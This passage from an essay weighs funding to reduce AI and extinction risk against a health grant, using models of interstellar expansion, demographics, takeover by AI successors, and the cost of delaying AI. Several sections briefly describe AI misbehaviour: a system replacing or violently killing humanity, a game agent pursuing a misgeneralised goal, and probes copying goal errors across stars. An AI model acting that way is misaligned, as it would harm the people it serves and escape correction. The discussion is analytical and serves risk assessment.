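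The third mistake is to confuse the number of people a region could support with the number who will live there. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average. If that number settled at 1.66, the projections Thorstad cites imply that only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even if no catastrophe happened. The philosopher Will MacAskill's illustration of a long future on Earth has 5 × 10¹⁶ people, about two million times as many.

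Thorstad also puts population into the cubic growth model. He supposes that colonists need 1,000 years to fill a planet before crowding drives some of them on to a star five light years away, so the frontier advances at 0.5 per cent of the speed of light. The threshold for r falls from 0.000135 to 0.0000145, or one nullifying event every 69,000 years. At the old threshold the health grant becomes about 4,700 times as valuable as L. (He says 500 times, which does not fit the formula.)

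This last correction is too large because it assumes two inconsistent distances between stars. Thorstad puts stars five light years apart, which is typical near the Sun, but keeps Tarsney's density, which puts them about 36 light years apart. With the actual density near the Sun and Thorstad's slow frontier, the threshold is about 0.00005 events a year, or one every 20,000 years. The delay still weakens the case for L, but by much less than he suggests. The delay would be shorter if machines went ahead without waiting for planets to fill up, and Thorstad himself notes that digital populations designed to value expansion would be far more likely than humans to approach the largest size they could reach.

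Averaging also weakens the demographic argument. Suppose there is a 99.9 per cent chance that only 25 billion more people will be born and a 0.1 per cent chance of MacAskill's 5 × 10¹⁶. The expected number is 5 × 10¹³, 2,000 times the likely one. Thorstad's corrections describe the most probable futures well, and they matter a great deal to anyone who ignores small probabilities. For a strict maximiser, they lower the total only to the extent that they also apply in the unlikely futures with enormous populations. But even the maximiser should take seriously Thorstad's reply that if estimates of this kind left out three important factors, they have probably left out others, and nobody can say whether those would raise or lower the total.

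### Would smaller disasters matter as much?

All these comparisons assume that extinction is special because it is permanent, whereas the benefits of a health grant fade. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, question that assumption. They divide the percentage of all future lives that a disaster removes by the percentage of present lives it removes. For extinction both are 100 per cent, so the ratio is 1. If population recovers fully after a smaller disaster, the ratio is close to zero.

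Whether the population recovers depends on why people have children. Where resources limit population, as in Malthus's theory, survivors of a disaster have more land each and raise larger families until the population returns to its old size. If social norms fix family size instead, a disaster that kills half the population leaves it half as large indefinitely. In a third model, by the economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro, labour shortages raise survivors' wages, which encourages them to have children but also makes time away from work more expensive. When Alexandrie and Eden put standard numbers into this model, population partly recovers from losses of less than 13 per cent, while larger losses grow worse over time. The ratio is worst, well above 1, for disasters that kill about 35 per cent of people. Alexandrie and Eden warn against relying on the exact figures.

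Alexandrie and Eden's more robust result concerns disasters that destroy people and capital in equal proportion. A war that killed half the population and wrecked half the factories would leave wages and wealth per person unchanged, so in economic models survivors have no reason to have more children. The same reasoning applies to adding people and capital in equal proportion. Alexandrie and Eden estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets saves a life, and that $40,000 of extra capital for each person saved would keep wages and wealth per person unchanged. If the future holds 10²⁴ people, every $100 spent in this way adds 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives, about 1,000 times what Greaves and MacAskill estimate for biosecurity.

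In Tarsney's terms, $1 million would save 22 people and make every later generation larger by about three parts in a billion. His L would raise the chance of having later generations at all by two parts in 100 trillion, so the nets and capital would do about 140,000 times as much good as L. With Todd's much higher estimate of p, L would do 36 times as much good as they would. The result therefore depends on p as well as on fertility.

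Alexandrie and Eden also implicitly assume that governments have already spent money on each danger until another dollar spent on any of them would bring the same short-term benefit. If governments neglect unprecedented disasters more than familiar ones, as seems likely, the next dollar spent on preventing extinction does more good than their theory implies.

The argument also depends on fertility following the same rules indefinitely, which Alexandrie and Eden call questionable. The argument fits an Earth whose population is far below what energy and land could support. It does not fit the cubic growth model, where the number of settled stars determines the population and a few extra people today make no difference to it. Alexandrie and Eden accept that resources could limit population again, either because evolution favours large families or because machine labour multiplies until it runs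 short of energy or land. An industrial explosion would bring back those limits within decades. Population would then level off, and extinction would once again be the only disaster from which it would not recover, although anything that permanently enlarged the supply of resources would also have a lasting effect.

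## What the choice means for AI risk work

Tarsney measures success by whether an intelligent civilisation exists in the year 3022. This works for an asteroid or a pandemic, which would leave nobody behind, but not for AI, because a system that replaced humanity could also count as an intelligent civilisation. In that case, a grant that prevented the takeover would have no measured benefit after 3022.

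### A different target

The target should instead be a civilisation whose existence is better than its absence. This requires one more number. Let *a* be the value of a future run by AI successors, as a share of the value of an equally large and durable future in which humans stay in charge. If the successors have lives as good as ours, *a* is 1. If they feel nothing and create nothing worthwhile, it is 0, and if they cause more suffering than happiness, it is negative. The value of preventing a takeover is then:

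(1 − a) × the value of preventing extinction

The next table applies this to L, the $1 million grant, using the original p and Space Opera values. If L's only effect is to prevent a takeover, it beats the health grant when r, the rate of nullifying events, is below the value shown.

| Value of AI successors' future (a) | Cubic growth model | Steady state model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as good as ours) | never | never |
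| 0.9 | 0.000076 | never |
| 0.5 | 0.00011 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0 (worthless) | 0.000135 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| −1 (as bad as ours is good) | 0.00016 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ |

If civilisation settles other star systems, the answer is almost the same for any *a* between −1 and 0.5. Someone who thinks AI successors would matter half as much as we do should therefore care nearly as much about the size of the future as someone who thinks they would not matter at all. If civilisation stays on Earth, the answer changes more easily, because L is never worth more than 6 valons for a civilisation of the present size, and a tenth of that is less than the value of the health grant.

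Nobody knows what *a* is. It depends on whether the systems would have experiences, whether those experiences would be good, and whether the systems would value anything we have reason to value. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that their future would be as good as ours, a 5 per cent chance that it would be as bad as ours would be good, and a 75 per cent chance that it would be worthless. Then *a* is 0.15. Tarsney is unsure whether this kind of averaging is right. Uncertainty about whether a digital mind feels anything seems partly factual, and expected value handles factual uncertainty well. But it also seems partly moral, and many philosophers reject using expected value for moral uncertainty.

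An AI future might also be larger than a human one, because an AI with open-ended goals may be more likely to expand than a human society. Expansion makes it more important to know how good AI successors would be, though it is not evidence either way. Suppose the chance of settling other stars is 80 per cent for the AI and 10 per cent for humans. If settlement supplies nearly all the value, an AI future with an *a* of one eighth would be worth as much as a human one. But if *a* were −0.1, preventing a takeover would be worth 1.8 times as much as preventing extinction.

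Many people will object to the idea that a large enough population of happy machines can make up for the death of everyone alive. They can argue that killing people violates their rights, or that humanity's survival has value of its own. Neither argument depends on whether civilisation expands to other star systems. Even someone who cares only about maximising total welfare has to count the eight billion people a violent takeover would kill, and that loss is the same in both models.

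A human future might not be good either. Tarsney suggests that civilisations might swing between good and bad institutions or moral norms, so that good and bad periods roughly cancel. He doubts they would cancel exactly, because that would take an improbable coincidence. But even partial cancellation can greatly reduce the value of preventing extinction. If the future has a 55 per cent chance of being good and a 45 per cent chance of being equally bad, that value falls by nine tenths. This lowers the threshold for r in the cubic growth model only to 0.000076, but in the steady state model L can no longer beat the health grant at any r.

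### Survival or improvement

Forethought has argued that making surviving futures better may matter more than making survival more likely. The reasoning starts from a simple product:

value of the future = chance of survival × average quality × size

Suppose civilisation has a 90 per cent chance of survival, and the average surviving future achieves a quarter of what it could. Raising survival to 100 per cent would add 2.5 per cent of the greatest possible value. Raising quality to its maximum would add 67.5 per cent, or 27 times as much. A larger civilisation would multiply both gains equally, so the ratio is the same whether civilisation stays on Earth or spreads across the galaxy. The ratio compares only how much room there is for improvement, not how much a dollar spent on survival or quality would achieve.

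Expansion does change the comparison if improvements fade. Suppose that events which undo the effect of preventing extinction happen once every 100,000 years, while those which undo a moral or political reform happen once every 10,000. In the steady state model, the reform is worth a tenth of what it would be if its effect lasted as long as that of preventing extinction, but improving quality still has 2.7 times the potential of securing survival. In the cubic growth model, the same difference in durability divides the reform's value by 10,000, and securing survival has about 370 times the potential of improving quality. How long an effect lasts therefore matters much more under interstellar settlement than under a plateau.

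How long a reform's effects last depends on how societies change. If societies tend to return to some normal standard, the effects soon fade. If their values drift up and down at random, the effects may last. Tarsney points out that, under random drift, a society that starts one step higher would be one step higher, on average, at every later date, even though nobody could identify a particular state that the reform had preserved. Lock-in could also keep a reform in place.

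### Which work gains most from expansion

*Preventing extinction* is the work whose value depends most directly on the size of the future. If the average future is good, every extra star settled makes survival more valuable. This work also protects people alive now, so the case for it is strong under any of the three outcomes if it achieves enough for the money spent.

Alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, has an even closer link to expansion, because an AI's goals may determine both whether civilisation expands and what it does with the stars. The technical problem already occurs on a small scale. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes a model that learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the model still headed right. That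 error was harmless and easy to correct, but a self-replicating probe with a similar error would copy it at every star, and a correction from home would arrive years late. Interstellar settlement would therefore make alignment work done before departure much more valuable, provided that an AI made the decisions and its goals stayed fixed.

Alignment leaves open whose goals an AI should follow. A small group with obedient AI could seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Work to prevent this, such as spreading control of the most capable systems among several institutions, mainly changes the quality of the future, not whether a civilisation exists. Its long-run value therefore depends on how long the group would otherwise hold power. A dictatorship that collapsed within a century would matter enormously to the people under it but very little in the cubic growth model,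 where almost all the value comes later. One that kept control until its ships had left could impose its values on every colony.

*Protecting digital minds.* The benefit of this work depends on how much computing a civilisation does, so the largest increase in benefit comes before any starship leaves. With current chips, a full Dyson swarm could run 4 × 10²² brain-equivalents, about 3 billion times as many as could run on all the sunlight Earth absorbs. If one in a thousand of these minds were miserable, there would be five billion times as many miserable minds as there are people today. If digital minds can feel, their treatment would therefore be one of the largest questions about the future even if civilisation expanded only within the solar system. Settling other stars adds minds only slowly, and adds few if the settlers are humans who use little computing. Unlike preventing extinction,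 protecting digital minds also remains worthwhile if the average future is bad.

Rules for claiming resources in space do little for a civilisation that stays on Earth. They start to matter when someone can build a large part of a Dyson swarm. For other stars, they matter only if people agree on them before the first fast ships leave, because enforcing them afterwards would be slow and take a lot of resources. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states from claiming territory in space, but it has no rule for dividing the Sun's output.

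Sharing resources among groups does not necessarily raise expected value. Suppose there are ten groups, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of using resources well. On average, a tenth of the resources is used well whether one group takes everything or all ten take equal shares. But sharing cuts the chance that none of the resources are used well from 90 per cent to 35 per cent, which gives people who dislike large gambles a reason to prefer it. Someone who cares only about maximising expected value would need another reason to share, such as gains from trade. For example, groups that care mainly about Earth and hardly value distant stars could keep Earth and leave the stars to groups that want as many as possible. Both might then get nearly everything they want.

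In all these cases p is a net figure, because work on AI risk can backfire. For example, safety research might make AI systems more useful and so speed up a race to build them. If a project has a 51 per cent chance of lowering the risk and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit is a fiftieth of what it would be if the project were certain to lower the risk. Expansion multiplies the harm a project might do as well as the benefit, so it can't justify a project that is more likely to do harm.

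### The case without the far future

The case for AI risk work may not depend on a large future. Suppose $1 million lowers the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁷, as Todd's estimate implies. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 800 lives in expectation, compared with 333 for the health grant. At 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, the value that Tarsney uses, the same $1 million saves 0.00016 lives. The two grants save equal numbers if p is about one in 24 million, whatever the value of r and whether or not anyone builds starships or Dyson swarms.

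But the number of people alive today whom the grant would save depends on when the danger comes. If the reduction in risk is spread evenly over a century, the average person alive today, with about 40 years left, would live through only 40 per cent of it. The grant would then save about 320 people who are alive now, slightly fewer than the health grant, and each would have fewer years left. If most of the danger from AI falls in the next two decades, nearly all of the 800 would be people alive today.

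Governments routinely spend far more than $3,000 to save a life, so AI risk work can be less cost-effective and still justify public funding. Shulman and Thornley apply cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use to judge safety rules. They begin with Ord's estimates for the next century: a 10 per cent existential risk from AI, a 3 per cent existential risk from engineered pandemics, and a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply about a 17 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, or 1.85 per cent per decade. That puts an American's chance of dying in one within ten years at about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

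They then propose a ten-year programme of vaccine research, pathogen monitoring, nuclear diplomacy, AI safety research and similar measures, at a cost of less than $400 billion. They assume that it would lower the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation for the United States runs as follows:

- Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 of 330 million people in expectation.
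- The lowest value that the Department of Transportation uses for a life saved is $7 million, so the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, a discount rate of 7 per cent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The programme passes a cost-benefit test, and about 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans who were alive in 2025. If the programme reduces risk by 0.5 percentage points, each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the benefits are 20 times the costs.

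A programme can pass this test and still save fewer lives per dollar than the health grant. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points would save 5 million people worldwide at about $80,000 each, so $1 million would save 12 to 13 people. A reduction of 0.5 points would raise that to about 62. If only present lives count, the programme is a reasonable use of American taxes but a poor use of a charity's money.

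AI work might still be an exception. It receives at most $10 billion of the programme's money, about 3 per cent, although Ord's figures attribute over half the risk to AI. He puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent over the century. If that is spread evenly, the risk in one decade is about 1 per cent, and $10 billion would match the health grant by removing a twenty-fifth of that decade's risk. But the even spread is a weak assumption. Ord's 10 per cent combines a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20 per cent chance that it leads to existential catastrophe. For anyone who is sure that such AI will arrive within ten years, and who accepts the 20 per cent figure, the risk over roughly that period is 20 per cent.

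A commenter on the online version of *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* doubts that its argument carries over to other countries. Britain has a fifth as many people as the United States and puts about a fifth of the value on saving a life. The benefits to Britain would therefore be 25 times smaller for the same cost, and even the benefit-cost ratio of 20 would fall to 0.8. Thornley replies that countries could form a coalition and share the cost. That would work in theory, but the commenter notes that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach.

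The same commenter objects that a government should judge each part of a programme separately. The whole programme returns about $1.60 per dollar on the cautious figures, so some parts could easily return less than they cost. Thornley answers that each part would probably pass under less cautious assumptions. This is plausible for AI research, which is cheap compared with the risk it addresses, but it depends on a guess about how much risk the money removes. He adds that an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high. An agency that has to defend its spending may still find such a guess hard to use.

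### What a large future adds to the budget

The far future could justify almost any expense. Suppose a further programme would reduce existential risk by one in 10,000. At r = 10⁻⁵, the steady state model makes that worth 6 million health grants, or $6 trillion. In the cubic growth model it is worth $166 million trillion, more than a million years of the world's present economic output. (Both figures assume that health grants would keep their present yield at any scale.)

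Shulman and Thornley say that this argument "overshoots". A government that accepted it would have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove that government. They recommend cost-benefit analysis instead, and expect it to reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the most effective measures already pass a cost-benefit test and each one leaves less risk for the next to remove. For example, suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of spreading beyond 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 per cent. A measure that halves the first chance removes half a percentage point, but a second measure that halves the other chance then removes only a quarter of a point.

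This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but it doesn't show how quickly they set in for AI. Work on a technical problem might yield nothing until researchers had spent a great deal on it. In the cubic growth model, even a small remaining risk means a large loss of expected value, so "almost as much" may leave out a great deal.

The commenter also rejects the claim that policies based on the long term are "democratically unacceptable". In the commenter's view, politicians can legitimately lead voters towards a moral aim that most do not yet share, as some did in ending slavery, so the obstacle is the practical difficulty of keeping such a policy in place. Thornley agrees that people may argue on behalf of future generations, but he thinks it would be both wrong and unworkable for a government to go far beyond what its citizens are willing to pay to benefit them.

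That willingness can grow. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 per cent of participants judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when researchers also asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. If every American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild.

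Refuges, rules for distant stars and protections for digital minds that do not yet exist would do little for most people alive today. The choice between expansion and a plateau matters most for decisions about funding this kind of work. Whichever path civilisation takes, there is a case for research that might stop an AI system from killing everyone within twenty years.

### The cost of delay

Slowing AI development could give researchers more time to make it safe, but it would postpone the benefits, possibly including settlement of other star systems. Ćirković, in *Forecast for the Next Eon*, estimates how much a delay in settlement would waste. He supposes that a future civilisation will use the starlight of the whole local supercluster of galaxies to run very cold computers. Until it gets there, that energy escapes into space. If the civilisation could have used a tenth of it, a century's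 delay would lose 5 × 10⁶⁹ bits of computation. He divides this by 10²³ bits per person and gets 5 × 10⁴⁶ lost lifetimes.

The division appears to be wrong. Ćirković takes the 10²³ bits from Freeman Dyson, who meant them to cover about one second of human consciousness. An 80-year life has 2.5 billion seconds, so the loss would be about 2 × 10³⁷ lifetimes per century. That is close to the 10³⁸ that Bostrom gave in *Astronomical Waste*, the 2003 paper behind the Dyson Spheres estimate.

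Even the corrected number is a poor guide to policy, because the stars will go on shining for billions of years. The share of the future that a delay costs is more useful. If the whole curve of growth starts D years late, the value of every stage is the same as before, but civilisation has to survive D more years to reach it. The share lost is:

1 − e⁻ʳᴰ

Here r includes only catastrophes. For a given r, the loss does not depend on the shape of the curve, so it is the same whether a civilisation settles the galaxy, stops at a Dyson swarm or levels off on Earth. The next table assumes a ten-year delay and a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe from AI without the delay.

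| r (catastrophes per year) | Share of future value lost | Delay is worthwhile if it cuts the AI risk to below |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 9.5 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 10⁻³ | 1 per cent | 9.1 per cent |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 per cent | 9.91 per cent |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 per cent | 9.991 per cent |

Unless later catastrophes are very frequent, a small gain in safety is worth a ten-year delay. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. The formula gives a delay that long only if r is about 10⁻⁹. At r = 10⁻⁴, one percentage point justifies about 110 years, which is still longer than most advocates of a pause have in mind.

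Waiting has other risks. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and nuclear war imply an existential risk of about 0.3 per cent per decade. If advanced AI would have ended those dangers, a ten-year delay at r = 10⁻⁴ would have to cut the AI risk to about 9.6 per cent, rather than 9.91 per cent, to be worthwhile, which still looks like a modest requirement.

A ten-year pause in which nobody worked on safety would only delay the danger. If only careful developers paused, less careful ones could overtake them, and Shulman and Thornley warn that the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to release a system first. The case for an agreement to slow down that covers all the leading developers is therefore stronger than the case for a pause by one company.

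For people alive now, the trade-off can be much less favourable. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a ten-year delay would cost 60 million lives. To save as many of today's 8 billion people, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points, about eight times the cut shown in the table for r = 10⁻⁴. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk by almost four percentage points.

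These figures count every death equally. Most people who die are old, so saving them would add fewer years of life than extinction would take from the average victim, unless AI also slowed ageing. New medicines would also need trials and factories, so few of the benefits would come immediately. But people who are seriously ill now could reasonably object to a long delay that mainly helped future generations. A pause on only the most capable systems would harm them less, because researchers could keep using existing AI to look for treatments.
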